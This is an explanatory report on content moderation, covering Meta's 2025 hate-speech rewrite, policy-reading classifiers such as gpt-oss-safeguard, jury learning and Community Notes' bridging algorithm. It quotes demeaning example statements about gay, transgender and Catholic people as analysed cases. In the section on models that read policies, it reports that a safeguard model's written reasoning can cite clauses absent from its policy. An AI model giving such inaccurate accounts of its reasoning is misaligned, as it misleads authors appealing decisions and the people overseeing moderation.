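If a platform tries to avoid judgement by training a model to answer factual questions and letting software apply the rule to the answers, it may enforce the rule more strictly than people who have read it would. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, studied this with invented rules for office clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. They asked some people whether an item had the features that a rule prohibited, and asked others whether the item broke the rule. People found fewer violations when asked about the rule directly, although the rule depended only on those features. The average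 gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, but less than eight for comments.

### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate-speech policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". Comparing the new text with Meta's earlier version gives these results for four invented statements:

| Statement | Before 7 January 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | violation (insult about mental health) | allowed |
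| "Women should not be police officers" | violation (exclusion from work) | allowed |
| "Transgender women should not use women's toilets" | violation (exclusion from a space) | allowed |
| "Catholics are mentally ill" | violation (insult about mental health) | violation |

The labels an annotator correctly gave the first three statements on 6 January were wrong the next day because Meta had changed its rules. A classifier trained on those labels would have kept flagging posts that Meta now allowed.

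Meta's policy justifies the change about mental illness by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality" and the common, non-serious use of words like "weird". *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's broader reason, which was that he wanted to remove restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse".

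Several free-speech advocates approved of Meta's changes. FIRE, an American free-speech group, said they closely matched its own recommendations. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, praised Meta for loosening rules that restricted important social speech. A defender can add that laws and religious teachings treat men and women, or gay and straight people, differently. People can't argue about those differences on a platform that removes one side's position.

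Critics objected to what the new rule permits. GLAAD's *Meta and Mark Zuckerberg Remove Long-Standing Anti-LGBTQ Hate Speech Policies* (2024) called Meta's platforms unsafe for users and advertisers. Fortune (2025) quotes one critic calling the change "a tactic to earn favor", and reports that Meta deleted its statement that hate speech creates intimidation and may promote offline violence. The digital-rights group EFF at first welcomed the move towards freer expression and hoped Meta would apply it uniformly, not only to contentious American topics. It later objected that the policy would allow dehumanizing statements about certain vulnerable groups.

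The fourth statement in the table supports the complaint about uniformity. Reviewers can apply Meta's rule identically to every user while the rule gives Catholics a protection that it denies to gay people. Political and religious argument is a weak reason for the difference, because people argue about Catholicism too. Zuckerberg's appeal to "mainstream discourse" also weakens the claim that a written rule keeps any group's taste out of the decision. He makes the majority's way of talking a reason for the rule, even if no majority votes on individual posts.

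The rewrite also showed that a published rule can leave people unsure what it bans. Besides adding permissions, Meta deleted several examples of banned speech, including "I hate" followed by a protected group and calling transgender people "it". Schneider, who compared the versions for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online services' terms, listed many of the deletions as newly allowed speech, but Meta still bans some of that speech elsewhere in the new text. For example, it moved the ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment to another clause, and it still bans insults about dirtiness.

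Other deletions are harder to interpret. The Independent reported that the public policy only summarises the far more detailed rules that moderators enforce, which Meta usually keeps secret. A deletion from the summary therefore doesn't prove that moderators now allow the speech. When revising its rules on human exploitation, Facebook (2018) had rejected a plan to expand only the reviewers' guidelines, because that would separate them from the public standards and undermine transparency.

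### Models that read the policy

A conventional classifier learns a platform's policy only from thousands of labelled examples, so when the policy changes, the platform must relabel examples and retrain the model. A language model can instead read the policy itself along with each post.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a system of this kind that anyone can download in two sizes. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons through the policy in writing before it gives a verdict. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

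Suppose a platform's policy bans calling a protected group mentally ill. The model should report the post "Gay people are mentally ill" as a violation. If the platform then adds one sentence allowing such claims about sexual orientation, the same model should allow the post, without anyone relabelling a dataset. Someone should still test the new sentence on posts whose correct answers the platform has already decided.

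OpenAI acknowledges that having a model reason from a written policy is slow and expensive, and in its products it uses smaller classifiers to choose which content to send to the larger model. It also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model reasoning from the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that in its hardest test, the 120b model matched the reference labels on every supplied policy for 46.3% of inputs. One wrong verdict counted as a failure for the whole input, so accuracy per decision was higher. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, about 86% accuracy on each would produce that figure.

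The written reasoning could help with appeals by showing an author how the model reached its verdict. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given, so the author could end up appealing against a clause that doesn't exist.

Chakrabarti and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind CoPE, trained this much smaller model on policies that contradict one another. The same post appears in the training data as a violation under a strict policy and as acceptable under a lenient one. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will get many of these examples wrong, so the model has to use the policy's wording to classify them correctly.

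This works only if the policies are clear. The researchers tested each policy by having a language model reword it, then labelling the same posts under both versions. Where the labels differed, they looked for an ambiguity and revised the text. They repeated this until agreement between the two sets of labels scored above 0.9 out of 1. Policy writers could use the same check even if people were going to apply the rule.

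Models don't always follow an edited rule. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models, the newest from 2025, four invented sets of rules. The rules for product reviews banned all insults, while those for a live esports chat allowed most of them. When GPT-4.1 flagged a post, it was right 72% of the time under the review rules but only 51% under the chat rules. Dong and colleagues suspect that the models react to offensive words even when the rule permits them. Part of the drop may also occur because a permissive rule leaves fewer real violations to find, so false alarms make up more of what a model flags.

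The wording of an instruction can also matter. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), paraphrasing the instruction cut one small model's false alarm rate on a benchmark from 97% to 49%, while two other small models barely changed. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be less sensitive to wording, but a platform shouldn't assume that an edited sentence has had the intended effect.

### Who writes the rule and who interprets it

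Detailed guidelines settle disagreements between annotators by giving the decision to whoever writes the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the writer must choose one belief to encode, and may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. The dispute over Meta's rewrite was about such a choice. Critics objected to what the rule said, which better reviewer training would not have changed, and annotators could reach a κ of 0.78 under either version.

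Defenders of written rules can fairly reply that people could at least see what Meta had done. Meta's change log marked the altered lines, and critics and supporters were arguing about them within days. If Meta had quietly hired more lenient annotators instead, it could have moved many of the same posts from "violation" to "allowed" with much less public argument. But this defence covers only what a platform publishes, and Meta's reviewers also work from material that it doesn't publish.

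Models that read policies give more power to whoever writes the policy. Relabelling a dataset takes time and involves many people, some of whom may notice a problem. With a policy-reading model, one employee could change the treatment of millions of posts in an afternoon. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) worry especially that communities will deliberate less. Volunteer moderators learn what their community's rules mean, and when to change them, by arguing about hard cases. If a model decides those cases, the volunteers lose that practice and may start rewriting their rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions. Chakrabarti and colleagues are more hopeful, because a small community could use such a model to enforce its own rules without the staff or data that a large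 platform has.

Applying even a carefully written rule takes judgement. Meta allows a quoted slur "where the speaker's intention is clear", so a reviewer has to decide whether it is. Satire also requires reviewers to judge intention. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE only on policies that don't ask it to infer an author's intentions or decide whether a claim is true. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the exceptions on which many of Meta's hard cases depend.

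A platform can add more definitions and examples, but each one can raise new borderline cases, and reviewers have to learn them all. Röttger and colleagues cite Facebook guidelines for moderators, leaked in 2021, that ran to 300 pages. More detail may not produce a single correct answer. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label Reddit comments under a detailed scheme, with the earlier conversation in view. The researchers examined apparent disagreements and found that many reflected different but defensible readings of the same comment. If a platform names one of those readings as correct, it gets consistent labels, but an annotator who chose another has not necessarily misread the comment or the rule.

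## The case for keeping annotators' disagreement

Some researchers think a platform should keep all the defensible readings of a comment instead of naming one as correct. When people disagree about what is hateful, majority vote gives the decision to whichever group supplies the most annotators. That is a political choice, but it looks like arithmetic, so nobody has to defend it. These researchers want models to record who disagrees, so that someone can openly choose whose view should govern.

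Gordon and colleagues measured how closely the usual method matches the ratings of different groups of annotators. They used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five annotators from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). On a typical comment, about 74% of the annotators were White. The predictions of a standard model trained on the combined ratings differed from Asian annotators' own ratings by 0.83 points on average and from Black annotators' by 1.12. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes further, concluding from earlier research that majority vote silences minorities and typically defaults to a Western, White and male point of view.

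Some would also give extra weight to the people a post targets. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that these people suffer most of the harm and probably know most about it. The first reason is a moral claim, and a critic can answer that removing a post also affects its author, who may belong to a minority too. The second is a factual claim, and it is most plausible for insults that outsiders don't recognise.

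Using the majority label can also create a technical problem. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that two posts containing the same phrase may go to different annotators. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second don't, the model has to learn from contradictory labels, even if every annotator was consistent.

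### One prediction for each annotator

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to label each item with the share of annotators who objected to it. But with a share of 0.4, the objectors might be a random 40% of the panel or every Black annotator on it, and a platform that wanted to treat those cases differently couldn't tell them apart.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a model with a separate output for each annotator. A shared part of the model processes the text, and each output learns how one annotator labels. Because every label helps train the shared part, the model can predict how an annotator would judge a post they never saw.

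Eighteen annotators labelled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. One model predicted how all 18 would label each post and then took the majority of those predictions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels.

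The per-annotator model scored higher, but it caught only 60% of the posts that the majority had called hateful, compared with 69% for the standard model. Its flags were correct 59% of the time, compared with about half for the standard model. A platform more worried about leaving hateful posts up than about removing harmless ones might still prefer the standard model.

The predicted votes also show when a decision is doubtful. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured the split as p(1 − p), where p is the share of predicted votes for "hateful". The result is 0 when the votes are unanimous and 0.25 when they divide evenly. It averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't, roughly equivalent to splits of 17 to 1 and 14 to 4. A platform could send posts with closer votes to human moderators.

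The method needs many labels from each person. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts, some of the 82 annotators gave fewer than 100 labels, and the model beat the standard model on only two of six emotions. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) identify the same weakness in *Capturing perspectives of crowdsourced annotators in subjective learning tasks* and note that crowdsourcing makes it worse.

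The model built by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues preserves dissenting opinions but still ends with a majority vote, so those opinions can't prevail unless someone adopts a different rule.

### How jury learning works

Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning, which supplies such a rule. It borrows from recommender systems. Netflix can predict what a subscriber will think of a film from her past ratings and those of similar people, and jury learning predicts an annotator's rating of a comment in much the same way.

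The model first predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the new comment, using the text, the annotator's earlier ratings and the groups they belong to. Whoever runs the moderation system then sets the makeup of a jury, which usually has twelve seats. Each seat can require one characteristic, such as "woman", or several, such as "Black LGBTQ woman". The software fills the seats at random with annotators who fit, averages their predicted ratings, and does this for 100 different juries. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages, so a few unusual juries have little effect on it.

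Suppose a comment argues that women make poor soldiers. The model predicts that women would rate it 1.5 on average and men 0.7, and the platform treats an average of 1 or more as toxic. Changing the seats changes the verdict:

3 women and 9 men: (3 × 1.5 + 9 × 0.7) / 12 = 0.9, not toxic

6 women and 6 men: (6 × 1.5 + 6 × 0.7) / 12 = 1.1, toxic

Individual juries would differ because women disagree with one another, as do men. If the ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1.2, about 61% of the juries split evenly between women and men would find the comment toxic, compared with about 39% of the juries with three women. The operator sees how the juries' verdicts divide along with the overall verdict. She can also open one jury to see which members dissent and compare each with the rest of their group.

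Averaging reflects how strongly jurors feel, which a majority vote does not. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and the other nine rate it 0, the average is 1, so a quarter of the jury is enough to get the comment labelled toxic. That may be right for a slur that only its targets recognise. But choosing to average is another decision about whose view counts, and it is easier to overlook than the allocation of jury seats. For yes-or-no labels, jury learning instead uses a majority vote within each jury.

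The jury's makeup can also vary with the subject of the post. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which six seats are fixed and the other six go to women if a post contains "#metoo", or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". Someone has to write these conditions, and they would miss a post that attacks women without using the hashtag.

The model predicts the votes of "jurors" who never read or discuss the comment, so its accuracy matters a great deal. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the standard model. When Gordon and colleagues removed information about individuals and left only their groups, the error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from the information about individuals.

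### What moderators did with it

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to each design a twelve-seat jury for an imaginary platform. They saw a sample of the comments their jury would judge and allotted seats by race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers could analyse 16 of the juries.

The proportion of non-White members in the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. The annotators were 74% White, so non-White jurors held about nine of the twelve seats. Thirteen moderators said they aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. The form may have influenced their choices. It listed seven racial categories, and the average jury included 5.7 of them, which leaves few seats for any one group. A form that showed each group's share of the platform's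 users might have produced different juries.

On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the standard model's classifications. These changes were more common on disputed comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose classification changed, and 37% of the time about the rest. Jury learning also predicted the chosen jurors' ratings much better than the standard model did, with an average error of 0.62 against 1.05.

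These results show that the choice of jury probably matters, but they don't isolate its effect. The researchers compared the juries with a standard classifier, not with jury learning using a 74% White jury. Some classifications may have changed because jury learning predicts ratings better, whoever is on the jury. The researchers also didn't ask members of a real community whether the new decisions were better.

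### Asking the people a post is about

In Fleisig and colleagues' model, the operator doesn't choose whose ratings count. One part of the model predicts which group a text targets, and another predicts how members of that group would rate it. Its average error on the group's combined rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. The model is weakest at identifying the targeted group. In a check on 100 comments, it identified at least one of the right groups 81% of the time, so for about one comment in five it would have predicted the wrong people's ratings.

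For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited members of the targeted groups directly. They collected 40,000 labels on 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders judged whether each post would be toxic to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

When outsiders and members of the targeted group disagreed about a post, the outsiders were more often the ones who called it toxic, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jews. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. These results fit poorly with the idea that majority vote mainly leaves minorities exposed to harm. Giving targeted groups more say could lead to fewer removals in some cases and more in others.

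Suvarna and colleagues then trained a small language model on the targeted groups' labels and tested it on 669 other posts, again treating those groups' labels as correct. It was right 75.2% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 69.7%, OpenAI's moderation tool 63.6% and Perspective 58.6%. The comparison favours the small model, because only that model had been trained on posts of this kind, most of them partly or wholly machine-written.

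A second comparison shows how much the source of the labels mattered:

| Labels used to train the same model | Accuracy against the targeted groups' labels |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders only | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both | 74.9% |
| Targeted group only | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on these posts, even with outsiders' labels. The last two rows differ by two posts out of 669. That is weak evidence against majority vote, but this majority vote was unusual because half the voters belonged to the targeted group. Recruiting the right people seems to have provided most of the benefit that a more elaborate way of combining their labels might have brought.

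### When keeping the disagreement didn't help

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, report a less encouraging result. They used HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They say that three fixes applied after annotation all failed to recover what majority vote had lost. One of the three is training on majority labels, which is the usual practice, so the study really tested two alternatives:

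| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Share-based labels | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% |

Share-based labels made almost no difference on disputed posts, and separate outputs made the results worse. These findings seem to contradict the Gab study, but the amount of data per annotator could explain the difference. The 18 Gab annotators supplied about 4,800 labels each on average, while Muhumuza and colleagues gave a separate output to anyone who had labelled at least 50 training posts, so some outputs had very little to learn from.

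The test was also poorly suited to the method's purpose. It counted only one answer per post as correct, so a model got no credit for accurately predicting the dissenting annotator's label. Muhumuza and colleagues also averaged all 106 outputs to reach a decision, which they acknowledge can hide minority views the model has learned. They couldn't test jury learning because HateXplain has no information about annotators' backgrounds.

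Separate outputs lowered the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, from 71% to 49.5% on disputes between "hate speech" and "offensive". This would help a platform that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers, though it would also give them more cases to review.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that platforms should change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale and recruiting annotators from the communities concerned. Because these annotators would spend their working hours reading abuse of people like themselves, the researchers also call for proper pay, content warnings and mental-health support.

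### Does a group's seat represent its members?

Members of a group disagree, so marking a seat "LGBTQ" doesn't determine which LGBTQ people it represents. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that attitudes towards reclaimed slurs, which a group's members have adopted for their own use, vary within communities. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that modelling people by group can harden the boundaries between groups and hide differences within them. If a group supplies few labels, the predictions may just reproduce stereotypes about it.

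Gordon and colleagues reply that their model predicts individuals' judgements and shows how much they differ. Their software also does not fill a seat when too few annotators fit the description. That prevents some bad guesses, but it leaves small groups without a seat until someone recruits more annotators from them. The test data included 9,087 White annotators and only 54 conservative Hispanic men.

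A platform could try to fill such gaps by asking a language model to answer as a member of the missing group. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) found that these answers matched people's ratings moderately well. But in *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that the larger models they tested were more confident than the smaller ones in labels that matched no human annotator's. A platform that relied on confidence to catch bad answers could therefore miss such labels.

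A related objection is that demographic characteristics are weak predictors of how a particular person will vote. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on a sample of the data that Gordon and colleagues used. They added a component for each demographic group to a per-annotator model, then shuffled people between the groups at random. The model performed just as well with the shuffled groups. For women's labels, the F1 score was 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones.

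*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a language model and five other datasets. Telling the model which annotator was answering helped far more than giving it the annotator's age, gender, race and education. Those details gave almost no benefit for annotators the model hadn't seen in training. When they did help, it was mainly for annotators whose combination of details was unique and so identified them individually.

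Other research suggests that demographics can help. Xu and colleagues built a model that routes each prediction through different components according to the annotator's demographics. On the same toxicity data, it outperformed every other model they tested, for every group. Their own version of jury learning did much worse on that data, although it was often second best elsewhere. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) also reports a different conclusion from the 2023 shuffling study on the same data. Whether demographics help seems to depend on the model and the subject. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues themselves expected demographics to help more with comments about the groups concerned, where Goyal and colleagues had found that identity affected labels.

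Even if demographics predict individuals poorly, allotting seats by group can change decisions. In the example of the comment about soldiers, women's average rating was more than twice men's. With a standard deviation of 1.2, a randomly chosen man would still rate the comment higher than a randomly chosen woman roughly a third of the time. Gender would therefore predict one person's vote poorly, but how the twelve seats were divided between men and women would still decide the verdict. The objection is stronger against anyone who treats one juror's vote as her group's view.

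A platform could also group annotators by how far their labels agree, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes. Fleisig and colleagues found that an annotator's race, the kinds of social media she used and whether she thought toxic posts were a problem predicted her ratings as well as a full set of demographic details did. Allocating seats by opinion might represent the actual disagreement better. It would also make the political choice harder to avoid, because the operator would have to decide how many seats to give people who don't think toxic posts are a problem.

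### Who chooses the jury?

Jury learning shifts power from the people who labelled the data to whoever chooses the makeup of the jury. Fleisig and colleagues object that this person also has biases and may not recognise which group a comment targets. Matching the jury to the population is still a choice about whose judgements count. In Chen and Lee's simulations (*Whose Judgments Count?*, 2026), moderator pools that matched the US population still left Black and LGB users with the least protection from comments they found toxic.

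Gordon and colleagues accept that someone must choose the jury, and they want that choice to be public. They propose that platforms publish the composition of their juries and let anyone try out alternatives. People could then challenge who is on a jury, much as lawyers in an American court can challenge the exclusion of a juror. In their example of good practice, the founder of a news-sharing site brings in community members to agree on the jury.

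This would be more open than an ordinary majority vote, where outsiders rarely learn who the annotators were. But unlike a written rule, it does not give authors guidance or grounds for appeal. Gordon and colleagues also worry that a platform could blame the jury for an unpopular decision, and insist that the organisation using the classifier remains responsible for the decision.

A hostile operator could fill the jury with people who share his prejudices. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that choosing racist jurors will produce a racist model. He could already hire like-minded annotators or rewrite the guideline, but jury learning makes it easier to bias the model, because he can reuse an existing dataset and change the jurors in minutes. Publishing the jury's composition would expose him, but the method doesn't require him to.

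The data can also endanger annotators if it is misused. To fill jury seats by sexual orientation or religion, a platform has to record that information about each annotator. Removing names gives little protection. In the dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used, more than 90% of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to only one annotator. They add that in a country that persecutes a group, annotators from that group may not be able to identify themselves safely. A jury there could leave out the people most at risk from the posts it judges.

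## The case for requiring agreement across opposing groups

Whoever sets up a jury has to decide which groups get seats. Supporters of bridging would instead use people's past ratings to work out who usually disagrees with whom, and act only on what both sides accept. They would do this wherever values conflict, including when deciding which posts need correcting or what belongs at the top of a feed.

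Supporters of bridging argue that it is harder to capture than a majority vote. A faction can win a majority vote by turning up in larger numbers, but under bridging it also needs support from people who usually oppose it. Bridging also needs no central judge of truth. A company that relies on professional fact-checkers asks both sides to trust them, and some people don't. With bridging, the company still designs the test, but it doesn't rule on whether a particular claim about a vaccine or an election is misleading.

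Researchers have tried bridging in feeds, but its largest use is in Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections and context to posts.

### How a note gets published

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers called contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to the public only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful.

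New contributors to Community Notes can only rate notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), their rating score rises when their verdict on a note matches its eventual status and falls when it doesn't, and they can write notes once the score reaches five. This keeps careless raters from writing notes, but it also rewards people for guessing what the crowd will decide. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, cite an argument that such systems push minority raters towards the majority view.

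X's software treats "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating with a formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software learns the positions of raters and notes from the ratings alone, without labels for left or right, and places people who judge the same notes alike close together on a line. It multiplies the rater's position by the note's, so the predicted rating goes up when both are on the same side of zero and down when they are on opposite sides. The note's helpfulness is the support that remains after the model has adjusted for generous raters and for people favouring their own side.

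That is why X uses the helpfulness term rather than the average rating. A note needs a helpfulness term of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5 (Laprevotte, *Needs More Ratings*, 2026).

### Two notes with the same average

Suppose two notes each receive 32 "helpful" ratings and 8 "not helpful" ratings. Left-wing raters have a position of −1 and right-wing raters +1. The overall average is 0.3, and no rater is unusually lenient or strict.

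| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters | 32 helpful, 0 not | 16 helpful, 4 not |
| Right-wing raters | 0 helpful, 8 not | 16 helpful, 4 not |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Helpfulness, before penalties | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness, after penalties | 0.16 | 0.41 |

For note A, the formula has to predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right. If h is the note's helpfulness and p its position, then:

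Left: 0.3 + h − p = 1

Right: 0.3 + h + p = 0

Adding the two lines gives 0.6 + 2h = 1, so h is 0.2 and p is −0.5. In the model, the note's position accounts for most of the left's enthusiasm. Both sides give note B an average of 0.8, so its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

The last row of the table includes penalties that X uses to limit how much a few ratings can affect the model's estimates. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on position, so when support could reflect either a note's quality or its politics, the model tends to attribute it to politics. According to Laprevotte, the helpfulness penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If the raters' positions stay fixed, note A ends up at about 0.16 and note B at about 0.41, so only B can appear.

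Another 100 "helpful" ratings from the left would raise note A's average from 0.80 to 0.94, but would raise its helpfulness only to about 0.18. This is what supporters of bridging mean by resistance to capture.

The penalty also makes passing the threshold depend partly on how many ratings a note gets. A note with B's mix of ratings needs about 36 to pass. X also applies other checks, such as a minimum surplus of "helpful" ratings. It recalculates the scores every hour, so a note can appear and later disappear, until X locks its status two weeks after the note was created.

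### What notes do to sharing

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts on which contributors proposed notes between March and June 2023. X published notes on 6,753 of them. Because posts that get notes may differ in popularity from those that don't, the researchers compared each post that got a note with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without notes whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed nearly the same path until the note appeared. They treated the later difference as the effect of the note.

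| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

The two columns differ because notes arrive late. The averages in the study imply that about three-quarters of a post's reposts had already happened when its note appeared. Notes had the largest effect on posts that received them early.

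The method can't rule out every difference between posts that raters agreed to correct and posts they didn't. But when the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, they found no effect during that hour, as expected if the method works. They also cite X's own randomised test, which found that notes made people 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. Together, these results are good evidence that a published note reduces sharing.

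### Most notes never appear

X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte. Professional fact-checking may be no faster. During the 2022 American midterms, the median professional fact-check came out four days after a misleading story first appeared, though that delay isn't measured from a particular post. In a fast-moving crisis, either delay is too long. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites research by the think tank Demos, which found that users mostly couldn't see notes during the 2024 British riots.

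The share of notes that X publishes depends heavily on the subject. Andreou and Sirivianos used keywords to sort about a fifth of 2.33 million notes into topics. X had published 27.2% of the notes about scams, but only 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. It had published 10.85% of all notes.

A low publication rate on divisive topics could mean that the system is rejecting bad notes. Authors tend to write for their own side, and 71% of notes fell in their author's own camp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If X published every note, many posts would have a partisan argument beneath them.

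But many notes go unpublished because they get too few ratings, rather than because raters disagree. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that met every condition in X's main model except the helpfulness threshold. About a third had strong enough support on average and would have passed if similar ratings had kept coming. X labels these notes "needs more ratings", but 44% of the older ones received no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

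Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is at least as strong as that behind several notes X has already published. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X hadn't, and sampled raters judged them about as good as the notes that only X's rule had published. On notes that both rules published, the new rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours.

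### Meta's move to notes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and introduce community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It built its version on X's published algorithm. TikTok and Google have introduced similar schemes.

Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors must be over 18 and have an account more than six months old, and their ratings count only after they have given ten. A note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. The author of the post can't remove the note, but can ask for a review by different contributors. A note doesn't limit how widely the post can spread. Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes.

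By September 2026 Meta was reporting more than 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes and 200 million Americans who had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is about 0.036 notes per contributor. The totals don't show how many false posts went without a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked and found notes on only 3% of them. Contributors may have corrected other posts the website missed, but a gap this large suggests they aren't doing the work fact-checkers used to do.

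The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since the change. Mantzarlis (2026) concluded in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that amateurs behave differently from professionals.

Meta has begun testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. If the tests go well, it plans to publish notes there and phase out its fact-checkers. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes are not a sufficient replacement for fact-checking and asked Meta to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

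### Notes written by AI

Since July 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes, while people still rate them. An AI system can produce a note much sooner than a volunteer who has to find the post and look up a source, but it doesn't ease the shortage of ratings. Laprevotte argues that as the same volunteers have more notes to rate, choosing between notes becomes the main bottleneck.

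X could try to learn more from each rating. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes estimating the quality of each rater, so that notes need fewer ratings and are harder to manipulate. Such a model has to distinguish careless raters from thoughtful dissenters, even though both may disagree with most other raters.

### Silence where the sides can't agree

When contributors can't agree on a note, the post stays up without one. Critics object that this isn't neutral, because the lack of a note favours whoever posted the claim. This outcome is also most common on the most divisive subjects.

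Defenders of the requirement can reply that an unpublished note leaves the reader no worse informed, and that a platform can still remove dangerous posts under its written rules. A note that one side sees as an attack may also fail to persuade the people it is meant for.

This reply works for notes because a missing note is a fairly mild outcome. Bridging would be harder to defend as a rule for removing posts. If a platform required agreement across groups before removing an insult, each side could protect its own insults, and if it required agreement to keep a post up, each side could silence the other. Someone would have to choose what happens when the groups don't agree, and on the most divided subjects that choice would settle most cases.

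### Coordinated raters

Bridging makes it hard for one side to publish a note alone, but it lets one side block a note by refusing its support. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that became public about three hours after someone proposed it. The person who wrote the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost its "helpful" status within about a day. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though the note might have lost support anyway.

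*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study done with X staff, showed that coordinated raters can also create a false appearance of agreement. X has added defences against this, and because it publishes its ratings data and code, outsiders can look for coordinated rating themselves. Meta said it planned to release comparable data, but had not done so when the Oversight Board published *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* in March 2026.

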